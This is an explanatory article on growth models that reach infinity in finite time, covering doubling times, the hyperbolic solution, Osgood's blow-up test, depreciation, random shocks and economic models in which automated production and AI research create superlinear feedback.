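# What it means when a growth model reaches infinity in finite time

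## Growth that speeds up as it goes

A growth model is a set of equations for how a quantity, such as population, economic output or the quality of software, changes over time. In most growth models, the quantity stays finite at every future date. In some, it rises past every finite value before a definite date that can be calculated from the equations. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or blow-up, and the date is called the blow-up date, usually written t*.

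In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a model to world population, and its blow-up date was 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a related model to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE and got a blow-up date of 2047. More recent work concerns artificial intelligence. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, begin with the 1960 population date and then study a model in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that data and output in a model economy both become infinite by a finite date.

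### Doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, for example 3% a year. A convenient way to compare kinds of growth is by how long the quantity takes to double, and then to double again.

Under linear growth, the quantity rises by the same amount every year. Someone who starts with $1,000 and adds $100 a year needs ten years to reach $2,000, another twenty to reach $4,000 and another forty to reach $8,000. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

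Under exponential growth, the growth rate and the doubling time are both constant. Money at compound interest grows this way, and the American economy roughly has too. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones puts US growth at about 2% a year for the past 150 years, which means a doubling about every 35 years.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. The growth rate itself then rises, and the doublings come closer together. Sornette and Cauwels (2014) give an example in *Financial bubbles*. A population of two starts out growing at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles every time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years. The second, at 4%, takes 17.33 years, and the third, at 8%, takes 8.66 years.

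The table below shows how many years a population of two needs to reach various sizes under each kind of growth, if the first doubling takes 34.65 years in each case.

| Population | Linear | Exponential | Growth rate doubles at each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.65 | 34.65 | 34.65 |
| 8 | 104 | 69.3 | 51.98 |
| 16 | 243 | 104 | 60.64 |
| 32 | 520 | 139 | 64.97 |
| 1,024 | 17,706 | 312 | 69.16 |

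The times in the last column approach 69.3 years but never pass it. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, half of the total. The second takes half of the time that is left, the third takes half of what is left after that, and so on. Each doubling leaves time for another, so infinitely many fit into 69.3 years, and the population passes any given number before the time is up. Sornette and Cauwels compare this to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which must cover half the distance to its target, then half the remainder, and so on without end. The Greeks struggled with the idea that infinitely many steps could have a finite total, but modern mathematics can show that 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... equals 2.

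Growth looks ordinary for most of the 69.3 years, and nearly all of it happens at the end. After 60.64 years, seven-eighths of the way to the blow-up date, the population is still only 16.

### Differential equations

The growth rate in this example jumps at each doubling. Most growth models let it change smoothly, using a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity is changing. In the simplest case, the speed depends only on the quantity's current size. For a quantity x, dx/dt is this speed, the increase in x per unit of time. The equation dx/dt = 0.02x means that x is growing at 2% a year, whatever its size.

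Such a rule, together with a starting value, determines the whole future path. Roodman describes how a computer can trace a comet's path. It starts with the comet's position and velocity, calculates where the comet will be a nanosecond later, updates the velocity to account for the sun's pull, and repeats. Calculus gives the exact path by treating it as infinitely many infinitely small steps. The same procedure works for a population or an economy.

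A single family of equations covers all three kinds of growth in the table:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

Here a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly x affects its own increase. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts the cases by the power of x. If the power is 0 (ε = −1), x doesn't affect its own increase and growth is linear. If the power is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential. A power of 1 (ε = 0) gives exponential growth, because doubling x doubles its yearly increase. With any power above 1, doubling x more than doubles its yearly increase, so the growth rate rises with x. Economists and mathematicians call this superlinear feedback, and in this family of equations it always leads to a blow-up, however small ε is. The date of the blow-up depends on a, ε and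 the starting value.

In Sornette and Cauwels's example, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, which corresponds to ε = 1. If the rate rises continuously in proportion to the population, rather than jumping at each doubling, the blow-up comes after 50 years instead of 69.3.

With a smaller exponent, doubling times shrink more slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use ε = 0.39 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to illustrate what might happen once AI systems do all AI research, assuming that neither computing power nor data holds them back. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues stop there, but Li and colleagues continue the calculation and find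 that software quality reaches infinity after 19 months, so the infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in the last two months.

### Production, returns and ideas

Economists usually derive an equation like this for output from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. Roodman pictures the economy as one giant factory that uses labor, capital (buildings and machines), human capital (skills) and technology to produce goods and services. People consume much of the output and invest the rest in more inputs, which produce more output the following year. Whether growth slows down, holds steady or speeds up depends on how much the extra inputs add to output.

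Returns are constant if doubling the inputs doubles output, diminishing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. Returns normally diminish when only one input increases and the others stay fixed. A computer helps an office worker get more done, but a second computer on the same desk helps much less. Robert Solow, whose 1956 growth model is still the standard starting point, showed that for this reason adding capital alone cannot keep an economy growing exponentially.

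Production has constant returns to its physical inputs, meaning that doubling all of them doubles output. *Paul Romer*, Charles Jones's (2019) review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, sets out the usual argument. A company can double its output of computers by building an identical factory across the street and filling it with identical workers and materials. It doesn't need to invent the computer again, because both factories use the same design.

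This is possible because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A machine, a gallon of fuel or an hour of a surgeon's time can serve only one use at once. One of Romer's favorite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe for a drink of water, salts, minerals and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhea from dying of dehydration. Each dose needs its own ingredients, but the same recipe can save any number of children.

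Jones writes output as F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas, X is all the rival inputs and F is the production function. Doubling X alone doubles output, by the argument about the two factories. If better ideas are of any use, doubling A as well must more than double output, so there are increasing returns to ideas and rival inputs taken together.

Increasing returns produce a blow-up only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning that people can get more of them by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can buy more of them. Human labor today is barely accumulable, if at all, because people in most of the world have fewer children as they grow richer. For most of history, labor was accumulable. Roodman notes that better farming led mainly to more people, with little gain in living standards. In Solow's model, labor and technology grow at rates that output does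 not affect, and the economy settles down to a constant growth rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that constant returns to the accumulable inputs alone are enough for steady exponential growth, and that increasing returns to them produce a blow-up. Economists who write about infinite output often write about automation because, if machines can do the work of people, labor or something that replaces it becomes accumulable too. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish machines that can replicate themselves, because production is fully automated, from machines that can improve themselves, because research is fully automated. They find that self-replication would raise the growth rate dramatically even without self-improvement.

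Economists measure how far machines can substitute for people by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to a change in their relative price. Suppose machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. With σ = 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machine work for each hour of human work, so their spending on machines falls relative to their spending on people. With σ = 2, they use about 20% more, and the machines' share of spending rises.

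If σ is above 1, an economy with enough machines can keep raising output even if the amount of human work never changes. If σ is below 1, each input is essential, and a fixed amount of human work limits output no matter how many machines there are. Aghion and colleagues call the second case a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest essential input limits the total. σ also applies to tasks, such as diagnosis and surgery in a hospital, where slow surgery keeps patients waiting even if diagnosis is instant.

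### Two senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a solution stops having a finite value. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As a drop hangs from the tap, its neck thins, and the thinner it gets, the faster it thins. The equations for this process have a finite-time singularity at the moment the neck breaks and the drop falls.

Writers on the future of technology borrowed the word "singularity" and use it more loosely. A "technological singularity" can mean a literal infinity, but it often means only a time of very fast change, or the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Ord observes that futurists have applied the term to various turning points, often with "an almost mystical undertone". "Intelligence explosion" has a similar range of meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for a large but finite speed-up in which AI makes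 years of progress within months.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a finite date. They read the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as Type II, and think the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, has something closer to Type I in mind. This fits Ord's account, in which Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge.

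The two types are easy to confuse because growth speeds up in both. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord points out that many readers of the economic literature would nonetheless take these three months for the start of a blow-up.

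Whether accelerating growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. In Sornette and Cauwels's example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total of 69.3 years. If the second doubling instead took half of the first's 34.65 years, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, growth would still speed up, but only three doublings would fit into 69.3 years. The total time would increase without limit as doublings were added, so there would be no blow-up date. A record of accelerating growth is therefore not enough to establish a Type II explosion, even in the model that best fits the record.

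### What a date such as 2047 could mean

Solow once joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually, and another for it to exceed "any stated bound before Christmas". Most economists have preferred models in which output does not become infinite in finite time. In Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in 2047. This result is awkward for them because the model fits thousands of years of economic history quite well and is a close mathematical relative of Solow's own.

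Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord doubts that anybody working on such models of AI believes the quantity in them will really become infinite. But a model that gives infinite output in 2047 may still tell us something about the world. The equation might describe growth accurately until a few years before then, or it might have stopped describing it decades ago. The date might reflect a real feedback between wealth and invention, or it might owe more to the choice of a formula that has to reach infinity at some date.

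## When an equation reaches infinity in finite time

For equations of the form dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), the blow-up date depends only on the initial growth rate, g0, and the feedback exponent, ε, and a few lines of calculus are enough to derive it.

### Solving the equation

Dividing the equation by x gives the growth rate, a·x^ε. At the start, when x = x0, the growth rate is g0 = a·x0^ε.

The next step is to work with a new variable, z = x^(−ε), instead of x. When ε is above 0, z shrinks as x grows, and z = 0 corresponds to infinite x. By the chain rule,

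dz/dt = −ε·x^(−ε−1)·dx/dt = −ε·a

The right-hand side is a constant. So while x rises faster and faster, z falls in a straight line from its starting value, x0^(−ε), and hits zero at

t* = x0^(−ε) / (ε·a) = 1/(ε·g0)

Turning z back into x gives the whole path:

x = x0·(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε)

Growth of this form is called hyperbolic. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives the same solution in different notation. Ide and Sornette's *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* calls the equation the "normal form" of a finite-time singularity and lists physical systems with similar singularities, including black holes and a coin spinning on a table.

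The solution implies that x takes a time t*·(1 − M^(−ε)) to grow M-fold, and that its growth rate by then is g0·M^ε. The first doubling therefore takes t*·(1 − 2^(−ε)), and each later doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use ε = 0.39, which makes this factor about 0.76.

### Small and large exponents

The table below applies these formulas to a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year. Times are in years.

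| ε | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Blow-up (t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 76.8 | 153.5 | 230.3 | never |
| 0.1 | 68.6 | 123.0 | 166.3 | 333.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

With ε = 1, the growth rate is 30% a year once x has grown tenfold and 300% once it has grown a hundredfold. With ε = 0.1, the rates at those points are 3.8% and 4.8%.

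When the exponent ε is small, growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. With ε = 0.1, the growth rate rises from 3% to about 3.5% over the first 50 years. Growth rates in real economies vary by more than that from year to year, so 50 years of data might not reveal the feedback.

Solow (1994) made this point in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* about a group of then-popular models that produced steady growth by assuming exactly constant returns to capital (ε = 0). He then considered very slightly increasing returns, with ε = 0.05. Raising capital by 20% would then raise output by a little over 21%, a difference from constant returns that "might even be empirically undetectable". If a country invests a tenth of its output, and its capital is worth about one year's output, capital starts out growing at 10% a year and reaches infinity after 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200 years.

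Solow used the 200-year figure to criticize the assumption of exactly constant returns, not as a literal prediction. Even a tiny departure from that assumption changes the long-run result completely. Solow also did not think modelers could avoid the problem by supposing that the blow-up is a million years away. At an initial growth rate of 3%, that would require an ε of about 0.00003, which nobody could distinguish from zero.

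The table also shows that t* can be a poor guide to when x becomes very large. Hundredfold growth comes four months before the blow-up if ε = 1, but 210 years before it if ε = 0.1. The difference follows from a property of the solution that Ide and Sornette describe. Whenever the time left until t* shrinks by a given factor, x grows by a fixed factor. Each halving of the time left multiplies x by 2^(1/ε), which is 2 if ε = 1 and 1,024 if ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, x has therefore grown about a thousandfold when half of the time to the blow-up remains, and it would have grown by a factor of 10^20 when only 1% remains.

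Even if a model with a small ε has a blow-up date centuries away, its growth may become extraordinary long before then. Someone who wants to know when output will be a hundred times larger should calculate that date directly.

### A test for other equations

Many growth models lead to equations outside this family. For a general equation dx/dt = f(x), there is a test for blow-up that doesn't require solving the equation. Because x moves at speed f(x), it crosses a short stretch of length dx in a time of dx/f(x). Adding up the times for every stretch between x0 and infinity gives

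t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, x reaches infinity at that time; otherwise, x is finite at every date. According to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014), the mathematician W. F. Osgood established this test in 1898. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states the test for any f that is positive from x0 upward and has no abrupt jumps or infinitely steep stretches, then extends it to equations with delays.

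The next table applies the test to four equations, with "log" meaning the natural logarithm and x0 above 1.

| f(x) | Growth rate | Integral from x0 to infinity | Blow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | infinite | no |
| x·log x | log x | infinite | no |
| x·(log x)² | (log x)² | 1/log x0 | yes |
| x² | x | 1/x0 | yes |

The two middle rows are easiest to understand by substituting u = log x, because du/dt is the proportional growth rate of x. If f(x) = x·log x, then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and x is a "double exponential". If f(x) = x·(log x)², then du/dt = u², so u reaches infinity in finite time, and so does x.

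*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how similar assumptions can lead to such different results. In this model, an AI system takes over its own improvement once it is better at the work than human engineers. If its relative growth rate is proportional to its intelligence, the equation is of the x² type and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, growth is double exponential and intelligence stays finite at every finite time.

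The test also explains why Ord's example does not blow up, even though the growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month. The growth rate increases roughly with the square root of log x, which grows even more slowly than log x, so the integral is infinite.

Avoiding a blow-up does not make a model's predictions any more believable. Under the x·log x equation, with an initial growth rate of 3% a year and units in which log x0 = 1, x grows about 190-million-fold in 100 years. After 200 years it has grown by a factor of more than 10^174, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

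A growth rate of x·(log x)² produces a blow-up, even though it is eventually smaller than x^(1+ε) for every positive ε. Kendiukhov points out that no single function marks the boundary between blow-up and no blow-up. Multiplying x·log x by log(log x) leaves the integral infinite, while multiplying it by the square of log(log x) makes the integral finite. The same happens with further layers of logarithms.

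Whether the integral is finite depends only on how f behaves when x is extremely large. Two equations can be identical until x has grown a millionfold, after which one keeps its superlinear feedback and the other switches to exponential growth. Only the first reaches infinity in finite time, but no data from before the switch could distinguish them.

The test also works when the pace of growth changes over time for outside reasons. *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2013) covers equations in which f(x) is multiplied by a factor that depends on the date. With ε = 1 and an initial growth rate of 3%, the blow-up takes 33.3 years at the original pace. If the pace falls by 2% a year, all future years together are equivalent to 50 years at the original pace, so the blow-up still happens, after about 55 years. If the pace falls by 4% a year, they are equivalent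 to only 25 years, so there is no blow-up and x never grows more than fourfold.

### Depreciation

Machines wear out, buildings decay and people forget skills. Economists usually model such losses as a fixed percentage of the stock each year, d, which changes the equation to

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε) − d·x

The growth rate is now a·x^ε − d. Depreciation, d, is a constant percentage, but the feedback term, a·x^ε, rises with x. Suppose ε = 1, growth before depreciation starts at 8% a year, and depreciation is 5%, so net growth starts at 3%. When x has doubled, growth before depreciation is 16% and net growth is 11%. When x has grown tenfold, the figures are 80% and 75%, so depreciation hardly matters.

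*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro that uses the same reasoning for an economy in which capital and ideas reinforce each other. Most of the proof ignores depreciation. According to a remark at the end, the result still holds with depreciation because superlinear feedback outweighs any linear loss once the variables are large enough.

Depreciation does matter when x is small. Roodman solves the equation with the same substitution, z = x^(−ε), and finds a threshold at x = (d/a)^(1/ε), where growth and depreciation cancel. If x starts above the threshold, it reaches infinity in finite time, and if it starts below, it shrinks toward zero.

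Depreciation also delays the blow-up. In the example above, it comes after about 20 years, compared with 12.5 if nothing wore out. If growth before depreciation starts at 5.1% instead of 8%, barely above the threshold, it takes about 79 years. The formula t* = 1/(ε·g0) no longer applies. Using it with the first example's net growth rate of 3% would give 33 years, which is too late, because net growth speeds up faster than it would from the same starting rate without depreciation.

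Roodman illustrates the threshold with two simulations of an economy with four inputs: technology, capital, population and human capital. Population starts at 1 in both. The economy sinks into a poverty trap when the other three inputs start at 0.03107. If they start at 0.03117 instead, it stays nearly flat for a long time and then explodes around 1800, though Roodman picked that starting value to produce this date.

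Unless losses rise faster than the feedback, as they do in models with a ceiling, some starting values still lead to a blow-up.

### Errors in the exponent

The time to blow-up, t* = 1/(ε·g0), is inversely proportional to both ε and the initial growth rate g0, so an error in either one changes the predicted date. If ε = 1 and the initial growth rate turns out to be 2% instead of 3%, the blow-up moves from 33 years away to 50.

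The same absolute error in ε changes the blow-up date much more when ε is small. With 3% initial growth, the blow-up is 32 to 35 years away if ε is 1 ± 0.05, but 222 to 667 years away if ε is 0.1 ± 0.05. As ε approaches zero, the time to blow-up grows without limit, and at zero or below there is no blow-up.

The near future is much less sensitive to ε. With ε = 0.05, x grows tenfold in 72 years and reaches infinity after 667 years. With ε = −0.05, the growth rate slowly falls and x never reaches infinity, but it grows tenfold in 81 years. A forecaster who did not know the sign of ε could therefore predict the date of tenfold growth to within a decade, but could not predict whether x would ever reach infinity.

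An average blow-up date can also be meaningless. If ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the median time to blow-up is 333 years, but the mean is infinite because the blow-up date becomes arbitrarily distant as ε approaches zero. If ε might be negative, a forecast has to include the probability of no blow-up alongside any median date.

The sign of ε is uncertain in current work on AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that do AI research, and estimates how much progress each doubling of cumulative research brings. In this model, progress is self-reinforcing only if the returns to research exceed one both for making AI more efficient and for making it more capable. Returns of one correspond to ε = 0 in the growth equation.

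The central estimate for efficiency is barely above the threshold for a blow-up. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the threshold is a factor of 2, which corresponds to a return of one. The 95% intervals for the returns run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so both contain one. Because both returns have to exceed one, whether a blow-up occurs depends on the lower of the two. In the paper's simulations, the median of the lower return is below one, even though the central estimate of each return is above it. A blow-up date calculated from the central estimates would not reflect this uncertainty.

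More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. Chan and colleagues describe why existing estimates of the returns to AI research could be wrong. Most of the data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so researchers may have credited better software with progress that came from more computing power. That would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tool use, which would tend to make them too low. Imperfect measures of research labor could push the estimates in either direction.

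### Random shocks

In all the equations so far, the starting point completely determines the future. Wars, epidemics and lucky discoveries also affect real growth. Roodman imagines running world history many times from the same level of output in 10,000 BCE. In one run, people invent the wheel a thousand years early, and in another they never invent it.

Mathematicians model this by adding a random shock at every instant, which turns a single blow-up date into a range of possible dates. Without shocks, z falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. In *Fearless versus Fearful Speculative Financial Bubbles*, which models stock-market bubbles, shocks turn the line into a random walk that drifts downward, and the blow-up happens when the walk first reaches zero. *Power laws and stretched exponentials in a noisy finite-time-singularity model* analyzes a related equation and finds that the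 possible dates cluster around the date without shocks, with a long tail of much later dates.

Shocks can also prevent the blow-up. Lee (2024), in *Finite Time Explosion of Stochastic Differential Equations*, sorts equations by whether their solutions certainly blow up, blow up with some probability, or almost surely never blow up. The outcome depends on how the size of the shocks changes as x grows. If dx/dt = x², x still blows up when the shocks are always the same size, but not when they grow in proportion to x^5. In that case, the random movements outweigh the feedback at large values of x and keep bringing x back down before it can reach infinity.

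Even very weak random shocks can prevent a blow-up. In *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics*, Mao, Marion and Renshaw study a population that follows dx/dt = x·(b + a·x). With a = b = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, the population becomes infinite after about 1.1 units of time. Mao and colleagues prove that if a fluctuates randomly, the probability of a blow-up is zero, however small the fluctuations are.

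This happens because the shocks, like the feedback, are now proportional to x². Over very short periods, random movements are much larger than steady ones. In a ten-thousandth of a year, steady growth adds a ten-thousandth of its yearly amount, but the typical random movement is a hundredth of its yearly size. Once the population is large enough, a run of negative shocks makes it crash before it can reach infinity.

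Kendiukhov adds shocks of the same kind to the model of self-improving AI and simulates it for 200 periods. Without shocks, the model blows up after about 25 periods. With them, growth explodes after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third, and some runs never explode. The result of Mao and colleagues implies that an exact solution would almost surely never reach infinity, so the simulated explosions are either very large but finite surges or artifacts of the finite time steps. The simulated dates therefore only roughly illustrate how much shocks can vary the timing of rapid growth.

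In Roodman's model of world output, shocks grow faster than x but more slowly than the feedback does. This makes an explosion possible but not inevitable, though it is almost certain with the values Roodman estimates from history. Roodman chose this form of randomness partly because it keeps the equation solvable, and acknowledges that it may misstate how random economic history has been. Historical data can show how large shocks were at past levels of output, but provide little evidence of how large they would be near a blow-up, where their size matters most.

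Shocks make the feedback itself harder to detect, too. In Kendiukhov's simulations, hyperbolic growth with strong shocks can look like ordinary exponential growth.

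## How ideas, capital and automation create the feedback

Economic growth models derive the exponent ε in the equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε) from assumptions about production and research, and above all about which inputs can be accumulated.

### Growth with human labor

A standard production function is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the stock of ideas, or technology. The exponent α, which measures how much capital contributes, is about a third in modern economies, so 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%. People save a fixed share of output and turn it into new capital.

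If A and L stay the same, doubling K raises output by only 26%. Saving also rises by 26%, but the capital stock has doubled, so capital grows at a lower rate than before. In the growth equation, ε is α − 1, or about −2/3, while exponential growth would need an ε of zero.

New ideas can keep output growing, but in the standard models people have to find them, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. One measure of this difficulty is D (for diminishing returns), the percentage by which research effort must rise, after technology improves by 1%, to keep technology growing at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a D of about 3 for the whole economy. At that value, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by a third of 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological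 progress gradually slows toward zero.

In these models, investing more output does not increase the supply of human labor. A richer country can move a larger share of its workers into research, but only until everyone is a researcher. The feedback loop from output to inputs and back to output therefore breaks wherever the work needs a person.

### Machines in place of people

Aghion and colleagues work through several ways in which automation could close this gap.

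Their simplest example automates all production of goods. Capital can then do everything that labor did, α rises to 1, and the production function becomes Y = A·K. Trammell and Korinek interpret A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If A also rises, because someone keeps inventing better machines, the growth rate rises with it:

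growth rate of output = g + s·A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people save, and δ is depreciation. Suppose that g is 2%, that s·A starts at 5% and that machines never wear out. Output grows at 7% a year at first, at 12% after 35 years and at 22% after 70 years. This is a Type I explosion. Output never becomes infinite, because ideas still come from outside the loop and improve by 2% a year however many machines there are.

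The next example automates research and leaves the production of goods to people. Output is Y = A·L, with a fixed number of workers, and machines find the new ideas:

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries make the search easier if φ is above 0 and harder if it is below 0.

Better ideas raise output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital produces more ideas. To show that this leads to infinite output, Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of capital. With no depreciation and suitable units, ideas grow at the rate (K/A)·A^φ and capital grows at the rate A/K. In the product, K/A and A/K cancel, leaving A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, so their growth rate must be more than the square root of the product, A^(φ/2). This feedback is superlinear, with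 ε = φ/2, and produces a Type II explosion whenever φ is above 0.

People still make all the goods in this example, and the number of people never grows. Output becomes infinite anyway because ideas multiply what each worker can produce.

In another example, an AI system improves itself until its cognitive ability is infinite. If production also requires physical tasks, output becomes infinite only if the AI's discoveries make those tasks more productive without limit.

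Growth can speed up without a sudden breakthrough in robotics. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which a robot that can replace a worker is possible from the start but costs too much to be worth building. Ordinary technological progress raises wages while the robot's cost stays the same, so building robots eventually becomes profitable. Capital can then replace labor, and growth speeds up.

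### Loop gain

Aghion and colleagues also study an economy in which machines do only part of the work, in both production and research:

Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α)

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

The symbols are as follows.

- α is the share of tasks in goods production that machines do.
- β is the share of research tasks that machines do.
- σ is the effect of ideas on output: 1% more ideas raises output by σ%.
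- φ is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, as before, and is below 1.
- L is the number of workers and S is the amount of human research effort, both fixed.
- λ measures how much human effort adds to research. It does not affect whether the model blows up, because S is fixed.

Economists also use σ for the elasticity of substitution, but the σ in these equations is a different quantity. The elasticity in this model is exactly 1, a case economists call Cobb-Douglas. Human work never becomes useless, but enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of it. If the elasticity were below 1, a blow-up would require machines to do every task.

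Output becomes infinite in finite time if

γ = [σ/(1−α)]·[β/(1−φ)]

is greater than 1. γ (gamma) is the loop gain, the combined strength of the feedback after diminishing returns.

The first bracket is the effect of ideas on capital. A 1% increase in ideas raises output by σ%. Saving rises in proportion, so capital eventually rises by σ% too. The extra capital raises output by another ασ%, which leads to more capital, and so on. The total percentage rise in capital is σ·(1 + α + α² + ...), which equals σ/(1−α). The second bracket, β/(1−φ), is the effect of capital on ideas. If ideas first rise by 1%, the product of the two brackets is the percentage by which they rise after one trip around the loop.

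Suppose that α, β and φ are all 1/2. The first bracket is then 2σ and the second is 1, so γ = 2σ, and the economy explodes if σ is above 1/2. With σ = 1, a 1% improvement in ideas leads to a further 2%, then 4%, then 8%. With σ = 0.4, it leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, and the improvements add up to only 5%. With σ = 1/2, every round brings another 1%, and growth is exponential. In all three cases, people still do half the work in both production and research.

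The same formula covers the example in which machines do all the research and people make all the goods. In that example, α is 0 and both β and σ are 1, so γ = 1/(1−φ), which is above 1 when φ is above 0.

For the real economy, 1−φ corresponds to D. With D = 3, as in the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, automating all research but no production gives a loop gain of only 1/3. Such a loop amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere but cannot sustain growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek calculate that this automation would raise long-run technological growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. The increase is a factor of 1.5, the sum of the series 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ...

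If machines do some of the production too, the gain rises. With all research automated, σ = 1 and D = 3, the gain passes 1 when α is above 2/3, about twice capital's present share.

### The corrected proof

Aghion and colleagues published the right condition in 2019, but their proof contained an error. Philip Trammell noticed that the last step in a chain of inequalities was wrong and wrote a correct proof. Jones suspected there was a simpler proof and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a proof that Jones called elegant.

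The proof begins with a change of variables, much like the one that solves dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε). Instead of K and A, it uses

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out depreciation, and writing c1 and c2 for positive constants, the two equations become

dk/dt = c1·a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c2·k^m, with m = β/(1−α)

Each variable now grows at a speed that depends only on the other one, and m times n is the loop gain γ.

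The next step is to eliminate k. Together, the equations imply that k^(m+1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(n+1), so a power of a can replace k. Once a is large enough, its speed is at least

C·a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

where C is a positive constant. By the integral test, a becomes infinite in finite time if η (eta) is above 1. This happens when m(n+1) is greater than m+1, or more simply when m·n is greater than 1. Since m·n = γ, the proof is complete.

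The exponents also determine how fast the economy grows near the blow-up date. If α, β and φ are each 1/2 and σ is 1, then m is 1, n is 2 and η is 1.5. Each halving of the time left then multiplies ideas by 16, capital by 64 and output by 128.

Trammell and Korinek derive the threshold more briefly by assuming that capital stays in proportion to output. This gives the right condition for a blow-up but makes the explosion too fast, because in the full model capital takes time to build and falls further and further behind output. In the same example, the shorter derivation puts the blow-up much closer for a given level of ideas, so it implies that ideas grow only fourfold with each halving of the time left.

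### Feedback loops in AI research

A model with a single stock of ideas is too simple to describe AI, because several technologies affect how much research AI systems can do. Better software lets the same chips do more research, better chips run more software, and a richer economy can buy more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

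Each field contributes a term f/D to the technological loop, where f is the share of its research that machines do. If AI's research capacity rises by 1%, research effort in the field rises by f%, and the field's technology eventually improves by f/D%. For software and chips, that improvement directly raises AI's research capacity. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a less technical note based partly on early work for the same model, explains that the strengths of such loops add up and that progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

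When technology improves by 1%, research effort must rise by D% to keep progress at the same pace. Davidson and colleagues use a D of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy.

These numbers give the paper's thresholds for automating hardware research alone and for automating hardware and software research equally. Hardware contributes f/0.2, or 5f, which exceeds 1 when f is above 20%. Software adds f/1, for a total of 6f, which lowers the threshold to 17%.

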